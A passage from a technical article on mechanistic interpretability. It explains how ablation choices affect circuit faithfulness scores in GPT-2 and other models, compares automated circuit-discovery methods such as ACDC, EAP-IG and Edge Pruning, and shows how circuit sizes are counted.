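Researchers are still adding new replacement values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) mentions optimal ablation, which uses the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

The last two choices combine into four tests. Corrupting the circuit in a clean run should destroy performance, and corrupting everything else should leave it intact. Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run should bring performance back, and restoring everything else should not.

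Two of these tests, corrupting everything outside the circuit and restoring the circuit, measure whether the circuit is enough to do the task. They are not equivalent, because when researchers restore a circuit's nodes in a corrupted run, the clean signal can leave those nodes along connections outside the circuit. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit in a clean run blocks these routes.

The direction of patching also matters when researchers test single heads. The discussion below Heimersheim and Janiak's post gives the example of a model that needs two heads at once. Corrupting either head in a clean run breaks the answer, but restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't recover it, because the other is still corrupted. If either head is enough alone, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't break it.

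### The IOI circuit under other tests

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, varying three of the choices: nodes or edges, mean or resample ablation, and named or all token positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. The original 87% came from mean ablation of nodes with named positions.

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially.
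- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, and not only outside the positions named in the circuit, lowered the score consistently.

Node ablation is a looser test than edge ablation because it keeps every connection between the heads in the circuit, including connections that Wang and colleagues never claimed were part of it. Edge ablation gives a higher score despite being stricter, possibly because some of the connections it cuts lower the correct name's score, so cutting them increases the logit difference. Miller and colleagues were most concerned about edge ablation with named positions, because it best represents what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. The median score on that test was well over 100%, so the circuit as described favours the correct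 name much more strongly than the model does.

Smaller details also affected the score. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and the original experiment used only about seven per template. It was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") than second. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, but Miller and colleagues found that dividing for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher percentages, as in the example above.

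Like the hand-built circuit, some automatically found circuits score differently on the two name orders. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for IOI circuits that a fast automated method found in GPT-2. A circuit found on prompts where the repeated name comes second scored −0.12 on those prompts and 0.20 on prompts where it comes first. A circuit found on prompts where the repeated name comes first scored 0.12 on those prompts and −0.25 on the other order. Both circuits did better when the repeated name came first. This suggests that an average over both orders hides a difference in how well a circuit describes the model.

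Individual prompts varied even more. On some, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference. Much of this variation comes from dividing by a number close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is 20,000%, although the circuit is off by only about two logits. The middle half of the scores is better evidence of how much prompts vary, and it spans as much as 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

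de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did look for the worst cases. They measured KL divergence under resample ablation, which avoids the problem of dividing by a small logit difference, and examined the inputs on which the circuit and the model differed most. They tested the IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits. The IOI and Docstring circuits behaved unlike the model even on ordinary inputs from their own tasks. A search for the worst cases does not show how common they are, but together with the spread that Miller and colleagues found, it makes it unlikely that the IOI circuit's problem is only one of arithmetic.

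### Docstring: 58% under one test

The Docstring circuit's 58% accuracy came from resample ablation of whole heads at every token position. But Heimersheim and Janiak had described specific connections at specific positions, so Miller and colleagues tested those too.

With edge ablation, mean ablation gave much higher scores than resample ablation. Miller and colleagues wrote that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit much less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had used means. Restricting the test to the named token positions also changed the scores greatly, for both nodes and edges. The low scores suggest that the circuit's heads matter at positions the explanation doesn't mention.

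This last test depends partly on someone else's reading of the circuit, because Heimersheim and Janiak left some positions unspecified. According to the documentation page *Docstring official*, the code fills these gaps with all positions up to the end of the prompt, starting at the first argument in the definition that the docstring repeats. This reading lets the circuit use more positions, so it probably doesn't explain the low scores.

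Miller and colleagues also examined a circuit that Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 in Pythia 2.8B, a larger language model. The circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything in the model with means, the model chose the right sport about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With resample ablation it was never right, because every corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport and the replacement values carried over that wrong answer. Resample ablation can therefore add information as well as remove it. The circuit's accuracy was also 0% under resample ablation but far higher under mean ablation. This doesn't refute Nanda and colleagues, who only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

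### Matching the test to the claim

Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation partly defines the task. The best circuit depends on the ablation as well as the prompts, as the earlier IOI and toy transformer examples illustrate.

Miller and colleagues advise researchers to use the kind of ablation that matches what they claim about the circuit. Researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should ablate edges, and those who name token positions should test those positions. This advice settles two of the six choices, but it often doesn't settle whether to replace activations with means or with values from another prompt. Miller and colleagues therefore also ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to consider which task they expect the circuit to perform.

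Mean and resample ablation can give different results, as the IOI and Docstring experiments and later work on larger models show, although Hanna and colleagues wrote in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that they believed the results would be similar. In *Circuit Condensation*, which uses further training to shrink circuits, a Docstring circuit in Gemma-3-1B and another in Llama-3.2-3B were found with resample ablation but had an accuracy of 0.00 under mean ablation. A circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. Circuits that still worked after a change of ablation generally kept most of the model's edges, which makes sense because a smaller circuit leaves more of the model to replace. The paper compares sizes only between circuits tested with the same ablation, and does not claim that the circuits would work with the rest of the model set to zero.

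Changing the ablation method can also reverse a study's conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from different groups of inputs and found that each did slightly better on its own group, which suggested that the model had specialised parts. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resample ablation but in none with mean ablation, and it vanished with zero ablation. They concluded that it came from the replacement values and not from real specialisation.

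Other findings vary less with the type of ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests a method for finding the backup heads in the IOI circuit by ablating heads in combination. Its ranking of heads scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under four kinds of replacement, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples in its prompt to give sums that are one too high. Ablating a chosen set of heads eliminated this behaviour and restored ordinary addition under zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement tailored to each prompt. Both results concern which heads matter. Such claims may well be less sensitive to the type of ablation than claims about how much performance a circuit recovers when nearly everything else is ablated, because the experiments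 change far less of the model.

Researchers still disagree about which replacement is best. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation on the ground that it gives much more complete circuits than copying values from another prompt. It also reports that its circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that also replaces signals inside the circuit. For example, if a head only signals that a name is repeated, its output from another sentence with a repeated name should work equally well. Even one of this test's conditions proved much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test.

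*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models handle low-resource languages, shows a different weakness of zero ablation. On several languages, one selection of heads preserved the most accuracy when everything else was set to zero, but removing those heads from the intact model did much less damage than removing the heads in the proposed circuit. The high accuracy may have come from redundancy, or from silencing other heads that interfered with the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) is more cautious. It keeps a set of heads fixed and measures how much their effect changes with the ablation method, without assuming that one circuit is correct for every method.

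Comparisons between hand-built and automatically found circuits depend heavily on whether the test uses nodes or edges. Wang and colleagues tested nodes, while many automated searches select and test edges. In models with at least 410 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits kept 35% to 90% accuracy under zero ablation if every selected component could use all its outgoing connections. When the test allowed only the selected edges, accuracy was at most 0.5%. But on IOI, Miller and colleagues found that moving from nodes to edges raised the score. Because the change can go either way, researchers can't adjust the published 87% by a fixed amount to compare it with an automated circuit's score. They have to run both circuits through the same test.

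## How does an automated search find a circuit?

An ideal search would try every subgraph of a given size and return the one whose output is closest to the full model's. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this goal as an optimisation problem:

minimise the average of D(M, C) over the prompts, subject to |C| ≤ k

Here D measures the difference between the outputs of the model M and the circuit C, usually as KL divergence, and k is the maximum circuit size. Checking every possible circuit is infeasible. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, which gives 2^32,491 possible subgraphs, a number with nearly 10,000 digits. Practical searches therefore take shortcuts, each of which can miss good circuits.

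In a toy graph with four edges, edges a and b are redundant, so either one supplies 2 units of logit difference and both together supply only 2. Edge c supplies 1 unit and edge d supplies 0.1, so the full model has a logit difference of 3.1. With a budget of two edges, the best circuit contains c and either a or b, which recovers 3 of the 3.1 units, or 97%.

### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole graph and deletes edges greedily.

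1. Order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one by one. Replace the edge's signal with its value on the corrupted prompt, and keep every edge deleted so far corrupted as well.
3. Delete the edge for good if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold τ.
4. Continue until no edges are left to test.

If H is the graph that remains and e the edge under test, the rule in step 3 is

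delete e if KL(M ‖ H without e) − KL(M ‖ H) < τ

In the toy graph, we use the lost logit difference in place of KL divergence and set τ to 0.2. Removing a doesn't lower the logit difference because b still supplies the 2 units, so ACDC deletes a. Removing b would then lower it by 2, and removing c would lower it by 1, so ACDC keeps both. It deletes d because removing d lowers the difference by only 0.1. The result is {b, c}, the best possible pair.

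If the search had reached b first, it would have deleted b and kept a. Conmy and colleagues test the edges from later layers first, and they found one case in which the order changed their results. The model may still use an edge that ACDC leaves out, because the search may have reached that edge before its duplicate.

The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. If the toy graph had twenty edges like d, ACDC would delete all of them and lose 2 units. The threshold doesn't set the size of the circuit either, so researchers who want a particular size have to run the search several times with different values of τ.

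The main drawback is that each test requires a forward pass, one run of the model from input to output, and the number of tests grows with the number of edges. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, and consider ACDC impractical at that scale.

### Scoring every edge at once

Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy proposed a much faster search in 2023, edge attribution patching (EAP). Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes, explain that it replaces each ablation with a linear estimate of its effect. For an edge from node u to node v, the estimate is

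score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∇L

where z is u's output on the clean prompt and z′ its output on the corrupted one. L is a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which L changes when v's input changes slightly. If corruption lowers a signal by 3 units, and each unit lost adds 0.5 to the loss, the edge scores 1.5.

Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The basic version then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. It uses absolute scores because a faithful circuit also needs edges that lower the model's score for the correct answer.

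The linear estimate is often poor. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite an R² of about 0.27 between estimated and measured effects on Docstring, which means that the estimates account for only about a quarter of the variation. But redundancy would cause trouble even if every estimate were exact. Removing one edge at a time from the intact toy graph gives these scores:

| Edge | Loss when removed alone | Loss when ACDC tests it |
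|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 (deleted) |
| b | 0 | 2 (kept) |
| c | 1 | 1 (kept) |
| d | 0.1 | 0.1 (deleted) |

Keeping the two edges with the highest scores in the middle column gives {c, d}, which recovers 1.1 of the 3.1 units, or 35%. Edges a and b both appear useless because each is tested with the other still in place. ACDC does better because it tests b after deleting a. Real models also contain this kind of redundancy, such as the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

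Hanna and colleagues, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tried to improve the estimates with integrated gradients, a technique that researchers already used to measure the importance of input words. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at m points on a straight line from the corrupted input to the clean one:

score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

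Here x and x′ are the numerical representations of the two prompts. A single gradient can be zero at the clean prompt even when a larger change would affect the output. The gradient there is always zero if the loss is the KL divergence from the full model, because on the clean prompt this loss compares the model with itself. EAP therefore can't use KL divergence, but EAP-IG can.

Averaging also helps with redundancy. Suppose the redundant edges in the toy graph contribute 2 · min(1, a + b), where each signal runs from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean). At the clean end, a + b is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change in either signal has no effect and EAP scores both at zero. In the first half of the path, a + b is below the cap and each signal has a gradient of 2, so the average over the whole path is 1 for each, the same as c's score. A search limited to two edges may now return c with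 one of the redundant edges, for 97%, or both redundant edges without c, for 65%. EAP-IG can detect redundant edges, but its scores don't show that the second one adds nothing once the first is in the circuit.

Hanna and colleagues used five points, so in theory EAP-IG should take five times as long as EAP. In a test with *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, it took only 1.7 to 1.9 times as long.

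Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, along with circuits built from exact patching scores. EAP-IG was at least as faithful as EAP on every task when both used the task's own measure. The gap in normalised score was about 0.1 on Greater-Than for small circuits and at least 0.2 on naming the country of a capital. EAP failed badly on subject-verb agreement because it selected many heads but none of the edges leading into them. A head without clean input contributes nothing, so the researchers pruned these heads, which left the circuits empty when EAP was limited to 100 or 200 edges.

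On IOI, the circuits from exact scores quickly rose above 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 when the methods used logit difference, so estimation error was a serious problem there. EAP-IG's ranking agreed better with the exact one than EAP's did, but mainly among the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Its errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of the edges as a whole was no better.

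### Training a mask

A third type of search gives each part of the model an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, called a mask, and trains all the weights together. A weight of 1 lets the clean signal through and a weight of 0 replaces it with the corrupted one. The model's own parameters stay frozen. Training minimises

KL(M ‖ C) + λ · (size of C)

so each part has to improve the match by enough to justify its cost λ. In the toy graph, with lost logit difference in place of KL divergence and λ = 0.2, the totals are:

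| Edges kept | Lost logit difference | Size penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| b, c, d | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b, c | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| c, d | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The sets {a, c} and {b, c} tie for the lowest total. The objective scores whole sets of edges, so a second redundant edge adds to the penalty without reducing the loss. Gradient descent may still settle on a worse set, because it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

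Subnetwork probing, the older method, masks nodes. Steven Cao and colleagues designed it in 2021 to find parts of a network that hold linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to find circuits by training the mask on KL divergence and replacing masked activations with corrupted ones instead of zeros. After training, they rounded each mask weight to 0 or 1.

Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, gives every edge its own mask. Node i receives

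Σ [ w · y + (1 − w) · y′ ], summed over all earlier nodes

where y and y′ are an earlier node's clean and corrupted outputs and w is the weight of the edge from that node to i. Because each node now receives a different mixture, the model can no longer keep one running sum in the residual stream. It has to store every node's output separately, which takes much more memory.

Rounding would do harm if training left many weights near 0.5. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore draw each weight at random during training:

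w = min(1, max(0, 1.2 · s − 0.1)), with s = sigmoid( ⅔ · log(u / (1 − u)) + log α )

The random number u lies between 0 and 1, and training adjusts log α. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Stretching that range slightly at both ends, then setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, makes many weights exactly 0 or 1. A further penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target, which the researchers raise gradually during training. The method had trouble reaching very small circuits at first, so they added a mask for each node that can remove all of its outgoing edges at once.

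A weakness of learned masks is that an optimiser with enough freedom can apparently build a working subgraph from parts that the model never used together. Atkinson and Prakash describe an experiment in which Conmy and colleagues shuffled a model's attention weights, which should have destroyed its ability to do the task. Subnetwork probing and a method that scores heads still found subgraphs that seemed to do the task well, but ACDC did not. Edge Pruning has many more weights to adjust than subnetwork probing, so it would be worth running the same test on it.

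Researchers also disagree about which of the two 2023 methods was better at recovering known circuits. Conmy and colleagues favoured ACDC because it did best on most of their tasks. Atkinson and Prakash cite the scores across all tasks, which were 0.596 for ACDC and 0.692 for subnetwork probing, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Splitting each signal by its source

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces CD-T, a method that uses neither repeated ablation nor gradients. CD-T splits a head's output into a relevant part and an irrelevant part, then calculates how each passes through the later layers. The irrelevant part is usually the head's average output, and the relevant part is the deviation from that average on the current prompt.

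Suppose a head normally outputs 3 and outputs 5 on this prompt, so γ = 3 and β = 2. The next layer doubles its input and adds a constant of 1. Doubling gives β = 4 and γ = 6. CD-T then divides the constant in the same proportion, giving β = 4.4 and γ = 6.6, which add up to the layer's output of 11. The head's relevance to this layer is the size of β divided by the size of γ, 4.4 / 6.6, or about 0.67.

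The search works back from the output:

1. Calculate every earlier head's relevance to the current target, which is at first the model's output.
2. Add the most relevant heads to the circuit.
3. Remove any head whose absence improves the circuit's performance.
4. Make the newly chosen heads the next target, and repeat until the circuit performs about as well as the model or stops improving.

Hsu and colleagues say that their equations involve no approximation, and the relevant and irrelevant parts do always add up to the real signal. But how to divide the signal is partly a matter of convention. Attention multiplies a key by a query, and CD-T counts only the product of the two relevant parts as relevant. If the key is 2 + 3 and the query is 1 + 4, with the relevant part first, the full product is 25 and the relevant share is 2 × 1 = 2. Removing both relevant parts would lower the product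 from 25 to 12, a loss of 13. The relevance CD-T assigns can therefore be very different from the effect of an ablation.

Hsu and colleagues report that CD-T takes seconds, about as fast as EAP, while ACDC takes hours. On IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, CD-T needed fewer heads than EAP to match the full model's performance. They left ACDC out of this test because it was too slow, and did not run EAP-IG, which they expected to perform much like EAP on these tasks. CD-T can also treat a head at each token position as a separate node, which most fast searches can't do. The published version selects only attention heads, not MLPs or edges, and the user must tune how many heads it adds in each round.

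### Three searches on IOI in 2024

Bhaskar and colleagues ran ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on IOI sentences from 30 templates. All three circuits left out about 96.6% of GPT-2 Small's edges, keeping roughly 1,100, and each search ran on a single H100 GPU. The results date from 2024:

| Search | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 400 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
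| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | 0.88 | 11.3 hours | Not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.66 | 43 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.22 | 49 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

A circuit that chose between the two names at random would have a KL divergence of about 0.69, and ACDC's and EAP's circuits were worse than that. More examples did not help EAP, which suggests that the problem was its scoring method rather than a lack of data. Edge Pruning took hardly any longer with 100,000 examples because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed.

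Edge Pruning's advantage depended on the task. On IOI with 30 templates, its circuit with 1.2% of the edges was as faithful as ACDC's with 3.2%. It also clearly outperformed the other two methods on Greater-Than. With a single IOI template, or on a task with only "he" and "she" as answers, the three methods performed much more similarly until the circuits became very small. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that testing edges one at a time, or estimating their effects linearly, works well enough on such simple tasks.

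The comparison was fair in one important respect, because the researchers tested the circuits on sentences they had not used to find them. But they compared Edge Pruning with plain EAP, the scoring method from 2023, since the improved version, EAP-IG, appeared at about the same time as Edge Pruning. The result therefore shows that Edge Pruning beat plain EAP, but not by how much it would beat EAP-IG.

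### Choosing edges from the scores

A scoring method also needs a rule for choosing which edges to keep. Keeping the k highest-scoring edges can leave heads with no input, as happened with EAP on subject-verb agreement. Hanna and colleagues therefore built their circuits greedily from the output backwards, considering only edges that lead into nodes already in the circuit, and found that the resulting circuits were more faithful.

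In 2025, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and tried three changes to the selection.

- **Bootstrapping.** They recomputed the scores on ten random resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose sign was uncertain. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, 9.1% of edges with non-negligible scores were positive in some samples and negative in others.
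- **A ratio of positive edges.** Ranking by absolute score can select too many edges that lower the right answer's score. They filled a fixed share of the budget with the highest positive scores, and the rest by absolute score.
- **Integer programming.** They replaced the greedy rule with a solver that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score, given a maximum number of edges.

They tested these changes on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created so that researchers could compare searches on the same models, tasks and corrupted prompts. The benchmark evaluates circuits at many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculates two scores from the resulting curve of normalised faithfulness f:

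CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk and CPR = ∫ f dk, with k running from 0 to 1

Here k is the share of edges kept. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero when the circuit matches the full model perfectly at every size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that outperform the full model. CMD is therefore the better measure of how well a circuit explains the model.

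Integer programming with a ratio of positive edges improved CMD over the greedy rule in four of six combinations of model and task. The gains were small. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, for example, CMD fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294. Combined with bootstrapping, integer programming also improved CPR in four of the six combinations. Nikankin and colleagues call the gains in faithfulness modest and note that the solver becomes slow on larger models.

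Most usefully, they found that the solver achieved much higher total scores than the greedy rule, but its circuits were hardly more faithful. The toy graph shows how this can happen. The pair {c, d} has the highest total single-removal score, 1.1, but recovers 35%. Even a perfect solver would choose it, because the scores lack the information needed to identify a more faithful pair.

### Learning how to search

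Each of these searches starts from scratch on every new task. *MechRL* (Khadka, May 2026) trained a neural network to do the pruning on twelve behaviours, all variants of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, and then applied it to seven new behaviours. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the policy) learns from rewards which actions to take.

EAP-IG first reduces the graph of GPT-2 Small to the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. At each step, the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the remaining edges out of one node, or stop. After each cut, a single forward pass measures faithfulness as

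f = 1 − KL / KL(everything ablated)

The reward for a step is the change in

w · (1 − k/3,000) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left and τ is a target for faithfulness. Smaller circuits therefore earn more, but a large λ makes it costly to fall below the target. The policy picks the edges of a group one after another and re-scores the rest after each pick, so it can avoid removing two redundant edges together.

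Khadka compared the policy with ACDC and with greedy selection from EAP-IG scores, aiming for circuits with f of at least 0.9. The numbers of edges for six of the ten behaviours were:

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG, greedy | MechRL policy | Forward passes: ACDC / policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 11,918 / 2,528 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 100 | 464 | 4,383 / 2,529 |
| Docstring | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (f = 0.89) | 19,940 / 2,448 |
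| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 | 3,401 / 2,427 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 3,000 (short of 0.9) | 290 | 7,682 / 2,446 |
| Country to capital | 113 (f = 0.72) | 3,000 (f = 0.89) | 650 (f = 0.89) | 5,171 / 2,364 |

The EAP-IG column uses scores based on logit difference, and choosing edges from those scores takes no further forward passes. ACDC found smaller circuits than the policy on nine of the ten behaviours, though ACDC never reached the target on the country task. EAP-IG did well where a few edges produce most of the behaviour and poorly where the computation is spread across many. Switching its scores to KL divergence changed which tasks it failed on, but it still failed on some.

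The policy doesn't save computation at this scale either. Training it took about 600,000 forward passes, and adapting it to each new behaviour took roughly 40,000 more, which is more than ACDC needs in total. Without that adaptation, the policy would have to be used on about 100 behaviours to save as many passes as its training took, going by the passes in Khadka's comparison. Its unadapted circuits also fell short of 0.9 on at least four of the seven new behaviours.

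MechRL provides evidence that the scores are the weak point, as Nikankin and colleagues suspected. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in the policy's circuits ranked too low for EAP-IG to have included them in a circuit of the same size, yet removing those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours.

ACDC probably works well on narrow sets of prompts and less well when one circuit has to cover many kinds of sentence. That would explain why its good results in Khadka's tests seem to contradict those of Bhaskar and colleagues. Khadka used twenty pairs of prompts per behaviour and treated each sentence frame as a separate variant, while Bhaskar and colleagues mixed 30 templates. ACDC was also competitive in their single-template test.

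### Which searches are strongest now?

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, testing submissions to the benchmark on prompts that the entrants could not see. The strongest entry by CPR was Mondorf and colleagues' hybrid, which averages the scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG's scores. Three combinations of task and model have results for all the main methods. MCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and Qwen is a model with half a billion parameters.

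| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: MCQA, Qwen | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: MCQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |

Lower CMD scores and higher CPR scores are better. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7, so all these methods do better than chance. Nikankin and colleagues' entry, which Arad and colleagues single out for its CMD scores, isn't reliably better than the others. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1 8B, it scored 0.45, while plain EAP scored 0.09. A method that scores whole paths from input to output was also uneven, scoring 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 Small and 0.57 in Qwen.

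CMD is also not very sensitive to the quality of small circuits. It averages over the share of edges kept, so circuits with less than 5% of the edges get only a twentieth of the weight. A search whose circuits recovered nothing below 2% of the edges and were perfect from then on would have a CMD of about 0.02. A difference between 0.02 and 0.03 therefore doesn't show which search finds better small circuits, which are the only ones people can study in detail.

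Several newer methods change how the scores are calculated. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) modifies the backward pass in EAP to account for interactions between signals. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* replaces the gradient with a calculation called RelP, and reports that it works well for edges between heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1. *IBCircuit* (2026) belongs with the learned masks. It limits how much information passes through the circuit instead of counting its parts, and it beat the methods it was compared with when selecting edges for IOI and Greater-Than. Its results were mixed when selecting nodes, and ACDC did better with small circuits on Greater-Than.

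The leading methods score almost the same on easy tasks. On Greater-Than, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) reports scores of 95.8 for EAP and between 98.7 and 99.8 for EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned mask over edges.

On this evidence, EAP-IG is the best choice when speed matters or the model is large, and adding a learned mask to its scores improves task performance but takes more computation. For small circuits in GPT-2 Small, ACDC has the best recent results on narrow sets of prompts, and Edge Pruning has the best results on varied ones, though those results are from 2024. Khadka did not test Edge Pruning, and Bhaskar and colleagues did not test EAP-IG, so neither study compares all three.

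## When are two circuits the same size?

How much of GPT-2 Small the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues takes up depends on what one counts.

| Unit | IOI circuit | Full model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 144 | 18% |
| Heads at a token position | 26 | about 2,400 | 1.1% |
| Edges, one input per head | about 530 | about 11,600 | 4.5% |
| Edges, with separate query, key and value inputs | 963 | 32,491 | 3.0% |
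| The same edges, plus links inside each head | 1,041 | 32,923 | 3.2% |

The circuit's count in the second row is still 26 because each head in the circuit acts at only one position. The first two rows leave out the 12 MLPs, which Wang and colleagues never ablated when they tested the circuit. If the MLPs are counted as nodes, the circuit has 38 of the model's 156 components, or 24%.

Changing the unit can also reverse which of two circuits is smaller. Suppose another circuit had ten heads but used each one at every position. It would have fewer heads than the IOI circuit, but in a 16-token sentence it would use 160 head-position pairs, compared with the IOI circuit's 26. Most automated searches return circuits of this kind, in which one edge stands for the same connection at every position. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) chose edges separately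 at each position and matched such circuits on Greater-Than with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

### From groups of heads to a list of edges

Wang and colleagues drew their circuit as classes of heads with arrows between the classes. Conmy and colleagues needed a list of edges to compare with ACDC's output, so they connected every head in one class to every head in the next. Each arrow led either to the receiving heads' queries or to both their keys and values.

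These rules, together with the list of heads, are enough to reconstruct most of the count:

- The four S-inhibition heads feed the queries of all 13 heads that write names (the name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers), which makes 52 edges.
- The duplicate token and induction heads, seven in all, feed the keys and values of the four S-inhibition heads, which makes 56.
- The two previous token heads feed the keys and values of the four induction heads, which makes 16.

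The hand-built circuit has 124 edges between heads. Conmy and colleagues then added all 780 edges that begin or end at an MLP. The remaining 59 of the 963 edges connect the text and the heads to each other and to the output. MLP edges therefore make up about 81% of the circuit, although the explanation of it hardly covers MLPs. Leaving them out would reduce the circuit to 183 edges, but it would probably stop working, since the model preferred the wrong name when Wang and colleagues ablated the later MLPs.

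Greater-Than required a different compromise. Hanna and colleagues had found that the queries of the middle-layer heads depend on all the earlier layers. Conmy and colleagues calculated that these connections would make up more than half the circuit, so they kept only those from the early MLPs. They also connected the late MLPs to one another, but did not connect heads in the same group to each other.

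For Docstring, whether the hand-built circuit is larger or smaller than the automatically found one depends on how its heads are converted to edges. Conmy and colleagues counted 464 edges when they kept the eight heads with all their connections. They counted 37 when they kept only the connections that Heimersheim and Janiak had described and left out two heads (0.2 and 0.4) that they considered irrelevant on these prompts. One of their ACDC circuits had 258 edges, a little over half the first count and about seven times the second.

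Neither count is obviously right. The eight heads can have at most 126 connections among themselves, the text and the output, even including the links inside each head, so the figure of 464 must include connections to heads outside the circuit. If a test replaces the outputs of those outside heads, these connections can't affect the answer, because nothing the outside heads receive reaches it. If one counts only connections that can affect the answer, the eight-head circuit is about half the size of ACDC's.

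In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Chuqin Geng and colleagues ran into the same problem with InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to carry out known computations. InterpBench tests whole nodes, so a kept node sends its signal along all its outgoing edges. To reproduce this with edges, they kept every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit, which in one task turned 30 listed edges into 587. The converted circuit gave the same answers as the original, but many of the extra edges presumably lead to nodes whose outputs the test replaces.

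Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC, which selects edges, with subnetwork probing and a head-ranking method, which select nodes. They measured the node-based circuits by counting every edge between two selected nodes. A method that selects nodes cannot drop a useless edge between two useful nodes, so its circuits look larger than those of an equally good method that selects edges.

### Why published counts differ

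In October 2026, Geng and colleagues reported fewer edges than Conmy and colleagues did in 2023 for what appear to be the same circuits.

| Circuit | Conmy and colleagues | Geng and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 edges | 963 edges | 78 |
| Greater-Than | 262 edges | 235 edges | 27 |
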